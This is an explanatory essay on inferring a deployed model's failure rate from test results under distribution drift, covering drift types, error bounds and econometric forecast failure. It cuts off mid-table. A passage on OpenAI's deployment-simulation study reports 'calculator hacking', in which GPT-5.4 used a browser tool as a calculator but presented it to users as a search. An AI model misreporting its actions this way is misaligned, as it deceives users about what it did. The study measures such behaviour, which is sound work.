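# Bounding a deployed model's failure rate under drift from its fit on training data

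## The argument from training fit to a low failure rate in use

A machine-learning model is a function whose settings a computer adjusts until its outputs match recorded examples. A credit model learns from past loans, a diagnostic model from labelled scans, and an AI assistant from text and people's ratings of its answers. After release, the model runs on new cases, and the people who rely on it want to know how often it will fail. At first, their evidence is mostly how well the model did on the data that developers used to build it, or on similar data that they held back. Statisticians and engineers have long inferred failure rates in use from such results, but the inference works under conditions that deployment tends to disturb.

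*In-sample fit* is how closely a model matches its training data. Two common measures are training error, the average error on those data, and R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcomes that the model accounts for. Neither is a failure rate. Hult, Zachariah and Stoice (2022) write in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation* that the standard practice is to minimise the average loss on the training data as a stand-in for the loss on future data, and that this has limited theoretical guarantees.

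A *loss* is a number that scores one output, with higher numbers for worse outputs. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss over a stated distribution of cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write it as $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, for a model $f$, an input $X$ and a correct output $Y$. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the risk is the *failure rate*, the probability that the model's output on a case from that distribution is a failure. The *training distribution* is the distribution of cases that produced the training data, and the *deployment distribution* is the distribution of cases the model receives in use. A model can have a different failure rate on each.

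How often a program fails depends on the inputs its users give it, so two users of the same program can see quite different failure rates. Software engineers encountered this long before machine learning. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year for a user, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

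Suppose an assistant answers questions about documents. Its developers test it on 10,000 cases drawn independently from the training distribution and not used in training. It fails on 20 of them, a measured failure rate of 0.2%. If the assistant then handles a million cases, the natural forecast is about 2,000 failures, give or take sampling error.

### How deployment comes to differ from training

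*Drift* is any change after training in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the model. The first two are changes in $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, whose product is the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of an input $x$ and its correct output $y$.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct output for each input does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of buying habits that change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. Under *concept drift*, the correct output for a given input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in a bank's loan policy or the wider economy. An applicant whose file would have earned a good rating last year may then no longer deserve one. The model itself can also change while the world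 stays the same. For example, after its provider updates it overnight, an assistant may give a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly the day before.

The terms are less settled than this suggests. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with a first attempt to standardise them in 2012, and finds that new names and types have kept appearing since. A real change can also involve more than one type of drift. The credit-scoring paper classes rising wages as covariate shift, but if prices rise too, an income that once marked a safe borrower may stop doing so, which would be concept drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas make a similar point about medicine. In an epidemic a disease becomes more common, and mutations or partly effective vaccines may change its symptoms at the same time.

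### Why some shifts do no harm

Suppose that 9,000 of the assistant's test cases were short documents, with 9 failures, and 1,000 were long ones, with 11. Its failure rates are then 0.1% on short documents and 1.1% on long ones. In deployment, long documents make up 40% of the cases instead of 10%, and nothing else changes. The failure rate becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.1\% + 0.4 \times 1.1\% = 0.5\%,$$

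two and a half times the measured figure. Had the assistant failed on 0.2% of both kinds, the same shift would have left the rate at exactly 0.2%. And a shift towards short documents would have lowered the original rate. A change in the mix does harm only so far as it moves cases towards the kinds on which the model fails more.

Two quantities describe the size of such a shift. The *density ratio* is how many times more common a kind of input is in deployment than in training. It is 4 for long documents (40% against 10%) and 2/3 for short ones (60% against 90%). Multiplying each kind's test failures by its ratio and adding the results gives 11 × 4 + 9 × 2/3 = 50 failures per 10,000 cases, the same 0.5% as before. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here the distance is 30 percentage points, for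 the event "the document is long".

Total variation distance also caps how far a failure rate can move from one distribution to the other. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the general result that if a function stays between 0 and 1, as a failure score does, its expected values under the two distributions differ by at most this distance. In the example, the cap is 30 points, but the failure rate moved by only 0.3. The cap is a hundred times larger than the actual change because the distance takes no account of where the model fails. Concept drift can also raise the failure rate without changing the mix of inputs, so the distance has to cover inputs and correct outputs together.

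The dependence on mix is easy to find in real models. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the average score would be about 87%. With an even mix, it would be about 73%.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different one. Every shift detector they tried easily separated both new hospitals from the reference. The classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one) fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. On one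 of the four distance measures, the Mahalanobis distance, the hospital where AUC rose was about twice as far from the reference as the one where it fell, so using that distance to predict harm would have picked the wrong hospital.

Part of the explanation is that much of a model's input doesn't affect its predictions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, observe that when drift occurs in features irrelevant to the prediction, the distribution of the model's errors may change far less than the distribution of the data. People are poor at judging by eye which features those are. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Shifting the digit's position did the most damage, though to a person it was arguably the mildest of the distortions.

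The line between harmful and harmless shifts is partly a choice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calls a shift benign if accuracy changes by no more than sampling noise could explain, which is about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 samples. That rule is sensible for a classifier that errs on a tenth of its cases, but applied to the assistant, it would class a twentyfold rise in failures, from 0.2% to 4%, as benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead let the user set the tolerance in advance and allow it to be relative to the original risk, which better suits a system with rare failures.

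### Bounds, estimates and alarms

Methods for judging a deployed model give results of different strengths. A *bound* is a limit on the failure rate that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. An *estimate* is a best guess at the failure rate, without a guarantee. An *alarm* indicates only that something has changed.

Hult and colleagues give both an estimate and a bound for the errors of a model that predicts Californian house prices. Its average error on held-out data was about $36,000, which estimates the mean future error but gives little idea of how large any particular error might be. They also bound the errors on the next 100 predictions. With probability at least 80%, at least half of those errors will be within $25,000. To cover three quarters of the errors at the same confidence, the limit must be $48,000.

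The bound assumes that the held-out data and the future data are together *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws. For example, if the assistant's 9,000 short and 1,000 long documents are drawn at random without replacement, each draw slightly changes the odds for the next, but every order is equally likely. If the short documents all arrive in spring and the long ones in autumn, a document's place in the order predicts its length, so the documents are not exchangeable.

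*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) compares methods that predict a classifier's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers. Existing estimates were accurate on average, but for a sizeable fraction of shifts they badly understated the error, and by more as the true error grew. Earlier bounds were usually *vacuous*, meaning true but no lower than the worst possible value, such as a failure rate of at most 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg also stress that no method can bound the error under shift without some assumption. Estimates need an assumption too, though their users may not know what it is.

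A large rise in a model's alerts does not establish its failure rate. *Sepsis* is a dangerous reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use a model to alert staff to patients who may have it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, and found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% while the number of patients fell by 35%. But a hospital with fewer and sicker patients should produce more alerts per patient, and these counts alone cannot separate correct alerts from false ones.

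### The argument in four premises

The forecast of 2,000 failures in a million cases follows from the test record if four things are true. They are roughly the conditions Zhao sets out for reliability testing in general.

1. **The measured rate is close to the true rate on the training distribution.** A second, larger and more carefully judged sample from that distribution would falsify this if it gave a clearly different rate.
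2. **Deployment cases come from the training distribution or one near it.** A large total variation distance between the two would falsify this, whether or not failures rose.
3. **The deployed model is the one that the developers measured.** Different behaviour on the same inputs, beyond the ordinary randomness of its outputs, would falsify this.
4. **Failures are random enough for a rate to predict totals and worst cases.** Failures that arrive in bursts, so that totals scatter much more widely than independent chance allows, would falsify this.

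The conclusion can still be true when a premise is false, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect it. At the hospital whose images changed without harming the classifier, premise 2 was false, yet the staff would still have seen the accuracy they expected.

Developers have the most control over Premise 1, since they can buy more test cases. But more cases do not correct grading errors. If the person or program that graded the assistant missed half of its failures, the count should have been 40 instead of 20, and grading another 90,000 cases the same way would make the estimated failure rate more precise but still too low.

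OpenAI has tested premises 2 and 3 unusually directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that most pre-release evaluations use prompts chosen for being difficult, and so reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. They instead took conversations from an earlier model's users, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted again in real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across several releases as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was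 35.2.

Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from mismatches between the simulated environment and the live one, more than from changes in what users asked for. They tested this by running the released model on prompts from its own deployment, which removes any difference in prompts. Had the environments matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. "The model" in premise 3 therefore has to mean more than the trained network. Zhao also counts the system prompt, document retrieval, filters, caching and request routing, any of which a provider can change without retraining. The result from Williams and colleagues is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the old prompts came from the immediately preceding releases of the same product. OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match use after a major product change, a new tool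 or a world event.

Premise 4 gets the least attention, perhaps because it is built into the usual formulas. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined it for the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. Their analysis suggests that assuming independent, identically distributed test results can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests without failing. Using independent test cases, such as the assistant's 10,000, avoids that problem during testing but does not make the cases independent in use. One customer may upload five thousand contracts in a layout that the assistant misreads, so that all of them fail in one afternoon, even if the average failure rate over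 several years is 0.2%.

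## What training fit shows when nothing changes

Premise 1, that the measured failure rate is close to the true rate on the training distribution, can be false even without drift. The simplest case is when the rate is measured on the data used to train the model. Fitting moves a model's predictions towards the training outcomes, including their random noise, so its errors are smaller on those outcomes than on new ones. For least-squares regression, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, the size of this effect has an exact formula.

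### How far training error is too low

Suppose that each of $n$ outcomes is a weighted sum of $p$ input variables, with weights that never change, plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. In matrix form, $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$. The fitted values are $Hy$, where the matrix $H$ projects the outcomes onto the $p$-dimensional space of everything the coefficients can produce. The true signal $X\beta$ already lies in that space, so the projection leaves it alone, and the training errors are $(I - H)\varepsilon$. The noise has an expected squared length of $s^2$ in each of $n$ dimensions. The fit absorbs $p$ of them, which leaves an expected training error per observation of

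$$s^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right).$$

Now let the same inputs produce fresh outcomes with new noise $\varepsilon'$. The errors are $\varepsilon' - H\varepsilon$. The new noise contributes $ns^2$ to their expected squared length, and the old noise that the fit absorbed contributes another $ps^2$. The two are independent, so they add up to an expected error per observation of

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right).$$

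With $p = 50$ coefficients, $n = 200$ observations and a noise variance of $s^2 = 1$, the training error averages 0.75, and the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs averages 1.25. Statisticians call the difference, $2ps^2/n$, the *optimism* of the training error. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R^2*, derive the case of a single coefficient, where the average of $n$ old outcomes is the prediction for every new one and the expected squared error is $(n+1)/n$ times the variance of the outcomes. The figure of 1.25 depends on the favourable assumption that the inputs stay the same. If the new cases also bring new inputs, and the inputs are independent normal variables, the expected error with 50 coefficients rises to about 1.34.

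Several standard statistics correct for optimism. Mallows' $C_p$, in one common form, adds $2ps^2/n$ to the training error, which here gives 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) makes a similar correction for models that assign probabilities to outcomes. It is $2p$ minus twice the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the training data. Lower values are better. For regressions with normal noise of known variance, AIC and $C_p$ rank models identically.

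Suppose that the 200 outcomes are pure noise, unrelated to the inputs. In-sample R-squared still averages about 25%, because 50 coefficients can match some of the noise. Adjusted R-squared divides the squared errors by $n - p$ and the total variation by $n - 1$ before comparing them, and averages about zero. That correctly indicates that the inputs carry no information, but it is too high a score for the fitted model, whose predictions on new data are less accurate than simply predicting the mean outcome.

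Hawinkel and colleagues define a measure that does capture this. Their *out-of-sample R-squared* is 1 minus the ratio of the model's expected squared error on new cases to that of a "null model", which always predicts the average training outcome. In the pure-noise example it is 1 − 1.25/1.005, or about −24%. A negative value means that the model is expected to predict new cases less accurately than the average does. In-sample R-squared can't be negative in an ordinary regression, because the average is one of the fits available.

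$C_p$ and AIC also need a value of $p$ that accounts for any search over variables. For squared error, the general formula for optimism is $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the fitted value for outcome $y_i$. It measures how strongly each prediction follows the outcome it was fitted to. In least squares with variables chosen in advance, the covariances sum to $ps^2$. If an analyst searches a thousand variables and keeps the 50 that fit best, the sum is larger, and a correction with $p = 50$ is too small. A network that reproduces every noisy training outcome has an optimism of $2s^2$ and a training error of zero, however large $s^2$ is, so its perfect fit doesn't indicate its error on fresh outcomes.

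### What a low score on new data leaves open

A model may forecast badly because the outcomes are unpredictable, or because it had too little data to learn a pattern that exists. A test on new data measures the model's total error without separating these causes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a classifier's total error into three parts: the error that no classifier could avoid, the additional error of the best network of the chosen design, and the *estimation error*, which is the further error of the network that training actually produced.

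Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a minimum for the estimation error. They assume that each outcome is a predictable part plus noise, and that the noise is independent and identically distributed and has no connection with the predictors. For models whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes, they calculate a number $\mathcal{L}$, the *limits-to-learning gap*, which measures how much of the training noise ends up in the forecasts. It depends on the inputs and the fitting method, and not on what the model is forecasting. If $R^2_*$ is the score of a forecaster who knew the predictable part exactly, then in large samples

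$$R^2_* \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}}{1 + \mathcal{L}},$$

where $R^2_{\text{out}}$ is the measured out-of-sample R-squared. In the least-squares example, $\mathcal{L}$ is just $p/n$, or 0.25. Chen and colleagues compare the model with a forecast of zero, so for the pure-noise outcomes $R^2_{\text{out}}$ is −25%. The bound is then 0%, which is correct.

Their results for American stock returns are more surprising. They trained models on monthly data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. The inputs were up to 20,000 random nonlinear functions of a standard set of financial series. The measured out-of-sample R-squared was negative, but the lower bound on true predictability was about 20%. At 95% confidence, the bound was 19% with one kind of nonlinear function and 9% with another. The best of the other models they tried scored 1% to 2%.

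There is some evidence that the bound tracks something real. For the Treasury-bill rate, both the bound and the best model's score were 10%, and in simulations where Chen and colleagues knew the true predictability, the 95% bound never exceeded it. But for the yield on long-term government bonds, the bound was as high as 27% and the best score was 1%. Financial noise is not identically distributed either, so they had to rescale the series, clip extreme values and remove autocorrelation before applying the theory. Until some model gets much closer to 20% on returns, it seems reasonable to treat that figure as a conjecture about what is learnable. (Kelly works at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and Malamud is a consultant to it.)

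For people who rely on a deployed model, the gap is less important than it may appear. $R^2_*$ is the score of a better forecaster than the one they have, and their own model will keep making errors of the size the test measured. A large gap is a reason to look for more data or a different model, but not to expect fewer failures from the current one.

### Bounds for every model that training might have chosen

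Learning theory offers another way to get from training error to future error, without assuming a linear model or a particular kind of noise. A *uniform* bound holds for all the models in a class at once, so it holds for whichever one the training picks. Take a class of $N$ models and $n$ independent training cases. For any single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the chance of the training failure rate falling short of the true rate by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The chance of this happening to at least one of the $N$ models is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $Ne^{-2nt^2}$ equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the class satisfies

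$$\text{failure rate} \le \text{training failure rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$N$ is very large for a neural network. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, is one of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, so $\ln N$ is about 11 million. With a million training cases, the bound's added term is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing that term to one percentage point would take about 55 billion independent cases, and large language models have thousands of times more parameters than this network.

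The bound is so loose because it has to cover the worst network in the class. A large network can usually memorise even randomly assigned labels, which gives it zero training error and a failure rate no better than guessing. A bound that depends only on the size of the class and the training error is the same for that network as for a good one with the same fit. Finer bounds account for how far a trained network can be compressed, or how little training changed its parameters, and for some networks they are below 100%. They still tend to be much weaker than a simple test on held-out data. Bensalem and colleagues add that theorists usually have to work with much simpler models, such as linear ones, because large networks are too complex to analyse.

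### What held-out cases establish

If developers fix the model before they look at the test cases, $N$ is 1 and the problem disappears. For the assistant that failed 20 of 10,000 independent test cases, the formula above gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4% on the failure rate. An exact calculation does much better, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how rare the failures were. The number of failures in independent cases with a constant failure rate $q$ follows the binomial distribution, so the upper bound is the value of $q$ at which 20 or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

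$$\sum_{k=0}^{20} \binom{10{,}000}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10{,}000-k} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about 0.29%, or 2,900 failures in a million cases. Sampling error alone could therefore make the forecast of 2,000 too low by about 900.

Developers often test several candidates and release the best one, so the bound must again account for $N$, though $N is now small. Suppose the assistant was the best of 100 candidates, all fixed before the test. Dividing the 5% by 100 makes the bound hold for all of them at once and raises it only to about 0.39%, whereas correcting for $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ candidates would raise it far more. This correction is not enough if the developers use each candidate's test results to design the next one.

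With no failures, the sum has only one term, and the bound is the $q$ that solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, the bound is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the assistant had passed all 10,000 cases, its developers could have claimed a failure rate below 0.03%. To claim a rate below one in a million, they would need 3 million cases with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

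A similar calculation applies to limits on the size of an error. The method Hult and colleagues used on house prices can give a limit that the next error will exceed with probability at most $\alpha$, but the limit is finite only if there are at least $1/\alpha - 1$ held-out cases. A one-in-a-million guarantee therefore requires at least 999,999 cases.

### Failure rates too low to test

A few million test cases would be plenty for most uses of an assistant, but not for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the American requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement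 takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is far too few to distinguish a system that meets the target from one that is ten times worse.

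They then asked whether engineers could get there faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six bugs reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that a line fitted to six points holds across eleven further orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the tail of observed errors to rare failures requires a similar assumption. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. In a command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given mean time between failures was 22 times that mean after 40 failures and 70 times after 130.

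Using redundancy to get around this problem means assuming that the versions fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Even if an experiment did find independence in ordinary software, that would not establish it for ultra-reliable software, where a real coincidence might take more than a thousand years to appear.

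Systems that rarely have to act are an exception, because the testing required depends on the number of inputs rather than hours of operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be tested to their target in 16 days at a tenth of a second per input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The assistant is closer to this exception than to an autopilot because its developers can run many cases in parallel, but grading would be their bottleneck. Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

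### Whether prior evidence can fill the gap

Nobody judges a new aircraft from test hours alone. Engineers also know who built it, by what methods, and how similar designs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out how much this can help. In a simple version of their model, an observer's prior confidence is equivalent to $b$ hours of running without failure. After a further $t_0$ hours of testing without failure, the probability that the system survives another $t$ hours is

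$$\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}.$$

This equals one half when $t = b + t_0$. An observer with no prior confidence ($b = 0$) therefore needs to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more. If the goal is even odds of a million hours and there is time to test for only a thousand, $b$ has to be 999,000, which means the observer must believe nearly the whole claim before the test begins.

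Such a belief needs evidence of its own, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers had enough. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the eleventh will also succeed is 11/12. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, which is high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Combining this record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but they didn't think the improvement was dramatic. One response is to rely less on the software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate safety mechanisms as well.

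Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message was still valid. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as the one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands others had attributed to them. The limit depends on how much testing someone can do, and faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With so many test cases, sampling error matters less than whether the simulator and the program that grades the results are trustworthy.

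They also gave more weight to prior evidence that a program has no faults at all, such as proofs and careful reviews. Such evidence supports a failure rate of exactly zero better than it supports any particular small rate. The difference matters over long periods, because a system with a constant failure rate above zero will eventually fail, while one with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

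This reply is much weaker for machine learning. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a perfect model is unlikely to exist for any real-world task, because failures are too easy to find and there is usually no full specification against which to prove a model correct. The assistant's 20 failures already rule out perfection. Its developers could still use data from earlier releases. If the previous release failed 200 of 100,000 cases, and they were certain that both releases had the same failure rate, pooling the data would lower the upper bound from 0.29% to about 0.22%. That certainty is hard to justify, because Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

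All of these calculations also treat the failure probability per case as constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time that matters, which requires even more testing.

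## How a well-fitted model fails after a shift

The calculations so far assume that new cases come from the same process as the old ones. Economic forecasters can rarely count on that, and the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have worked out what happens to a model's accuracy when the process changes. In *Forecasting economic processes* (1998), they warn that in-sample fit may then be a poor guide to forecasts. According to their wider theory, some changes ruin the forecasts of an excellent model, while other, much larger changes are hard to detect in the data. Many model faults that look serious also do little to explain why forecasts suddenly go wrong.

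In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008), Clements and Hendry define *forecast failure* as forecasts significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data or its earlier forecasting record. A model can therefore forecast badly without failing. Even a good model of a very volatile series will make large errors, but its past errors will have been large too.

### Faults already counted in the record

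Suppose an outcome $y$ depends on two uncorrelated inputs:

$$y = \mu + b_1(x_1 - m_1) + b_2(x_2 - m_2) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean of the outcome, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of the inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean 0. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, with 0.80 from the first input, 0.15 from the second and 0.05 from the noise. With plenty of data, a model that uses both inputs has an R-squared of 95% and an error variance of 0.05, while one that uses only the first has an R-squared of 80% and an error variance of 0.20.

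The smaller model is *misspecified* because it omits something that affects the outcome, so its forecasts are less accurate than they could be. If the process is *stationary*, meaning that its means, variances and correlations stay constant, the omitted term still averages zero in new data. The forecasts are therefore still right on average, and their error variance is 0.20, as it was in the training data.

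The same applies to the assistant that failed 20 of 10,000 test cases. If it misreads tables, some of those 20 failures probably came from documents with tables. As long as such documents stay equally common, the flaw does not raise the failure rate above the measured 0.2%.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, note some exceptions. A model without an intercept can give biased forecasts even if nothing changes, and correlated errors can make its stated margin of error too narrow. Clements and Hendry also argue that imprecise coefficients and overfitting rarely cause forecast failure, unless the sample is very small relative to the number of variables. That exception applies to much of machine learning. In the earlier example with 50 coefficients and 200 observations, the error averaged 0.75 on the training data and about 1.34 on new cases. Anyone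 who compared the two without allowing for optimism would see a forecast failure even though nothing had changed.

### A shift in the mean and other changes

Suppose a forecaster has the true equation, with every coefficient correct. If the long-run mean then moves from $\mu$ to $\mu^*$ (a *location shift*), the forecasts are off by $d = \mu^* - \mu$ on average until someone changes the model. Hendry and Mizon derive this for a model with one input in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*. A better fit could not have prevented this error, because the model and the process were identical until the shift.

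With $d = 0.5$, the mean squared error is the noise variance plus the squared shift, 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, or six times what the record led anyone to expect. To turn this into a failure rate, count a forecast as a failure if it misses by more than twice the usual standard deviation of the errors, which is about 0.45. If the noise is normal, the failure rate rises from 4.6% to 59%. (The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of inputs and outcomes is 74 percentage points, so a bound based on distance would allow for the rise.)

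If the coefficients change but the means of the inputs and the outcome do not, the forecast error still averages zero but its variance rises. In the one-input case, a change from $b$ to $b^*$ makes the error $(b^* - b)(x - m) + \varepsilon$, which raises its variance by $(b^* - b)^2$ times the variance of the input.

Clements and Hendry simulated two series that each depend on the previous values of both. They changed every intercept and coefficient by between 30 and 100 standard deviations of the noise while keeping the long-run means the same. A plot of the result looks almost identical to one with no change. When they instead moved the long-run means by only three standard deviations, the break was obvious.

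Castle and colleagues extend the result to changes in the means of the inputs, but the extension holds only if the forecaster also updates $m_1$ and $m_2$. Otherwise, if the mean of an input with a coefficient of 0.5 rises by 1, forecasts rise by 0.5 on average, even if the outcome's mean doesn't change.

Even when the forecasts are unbiased, the added variance can greatly raise the failure rate. Hendry and Mizon give an example in which a changed coefficient multiplies the error variance by five, if the input has a variance of 1, and they observe that such a change can be hard to detect. Under the rule above, it would raise the failure rate from 4.6% to 37%. If a single input accounted for all of the 95%, reversing the sign of its coefficient would raise the error variance from 0.05 to 3.85, nearly 13 times the 0.30 that followed the location shift. Clements and Hendry are explaining why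 forecasts miss in the same direction for years, and the mean matters most for that, but changes in the coefficients also affect how often a model fails.

### Why the forecasts keep missing

Many forecasting models include a pull towards a long-run mean. In the simplest version, the forecast for the next period is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + a(\mu - y_t),$$

where $a$ is the share of the gap that usually closes in one period. Suppose that a series has fluctuated around 5 and that $a$ is 0.2. The mean then moves to 10, and the series settles there. Starting from 10, the model forecasts a fall to 9. The series stays near 10, and the next forecast is again about 9. The average error is $a(\mu^* - \mu) = 1$ in every period, because the model keeps forecasting a return to a level that the series has left for good. The forecast for two periods ahead is worse still, at 8.2.

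Econometricians used to call these *error-correction* models. Clements and Hendry prefer *equilibrium-correction* because the models do not correct this kind of error. The class is very large and includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (which forecast several series from their joint past) and the standard models of financial volatility.

Their main example is M1, a measure of British money that includes cash and current accounts. A 1984 law led banks to pay interest on current accounts. According to Hendry and Mizon, the rate rose over about six quarters from zero to nearly the rate on competing accounts, which then paid about 12% a year, and very large sums flowed in. Clements and Hendry used a model fitted to data from 1964 to mid-1985 to forecast the next four years. The model predicted falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes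 were outside the model's 95% intervals.

The model had measured the cost of holding money by the interest available elsewhere. Leaving out the interest on current accounts did no harm while that rate was zero, as it was for nearly all of the training period. Once forecasters subtracted the current-account rate from the rate available elsewhere, the model forecast well again with the same estimated coefficients. It had described people's behaviour correctly but lacked an input that had not mattered before. Clements and Hendry point out that no test on the training data can reveal in advance a failure caused by a later shift.

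### Correcting forecasts with recent errors

Nobody can correct for a shift before it happens, but forecasters can avoid repeating the resulting error. *Intercept correction* adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Let the forecast for period $t$ be $f_t = \mu + g_t$, where $g_t$ is the part that depends on the inputs. The corrected forecast is then

$$f_{t+1} + (y_t - f_t) = y_t + g_{t+1} - g_t.$$

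The mean has cancelled out, so it no longer matters if the model's value for the mean is out of date. *Differencing* the model, which means predicting the change from the latest outcome instead of the level, gives the same right-hand side.

The correction can make forecasts worse, because the latest error contains noise as well as any shift. In the example with an R-squared of 95%, the corrected forecast's error is the new noise minus the old noise, so its mean squared error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. That is a third of the uncorrected 0.30 after the shift of 0.5, but twice the uncorrected 0.05 when there is no shift. Adding the last error helps only if the squared shift is greater than 0.05, which means a shift larger than about 0.22, one standard deviation of the noise. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, similarly find that such methods reduce errors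 when the shift is large relative to the noise.

Averaging several recent errors reduces the error added before a shift but delays the improvement after it. The table gives each method's mean squared error before and after a permanent shift of 0.5.

| Method | No shift | 1st forecast after shift | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
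| Add the last error | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
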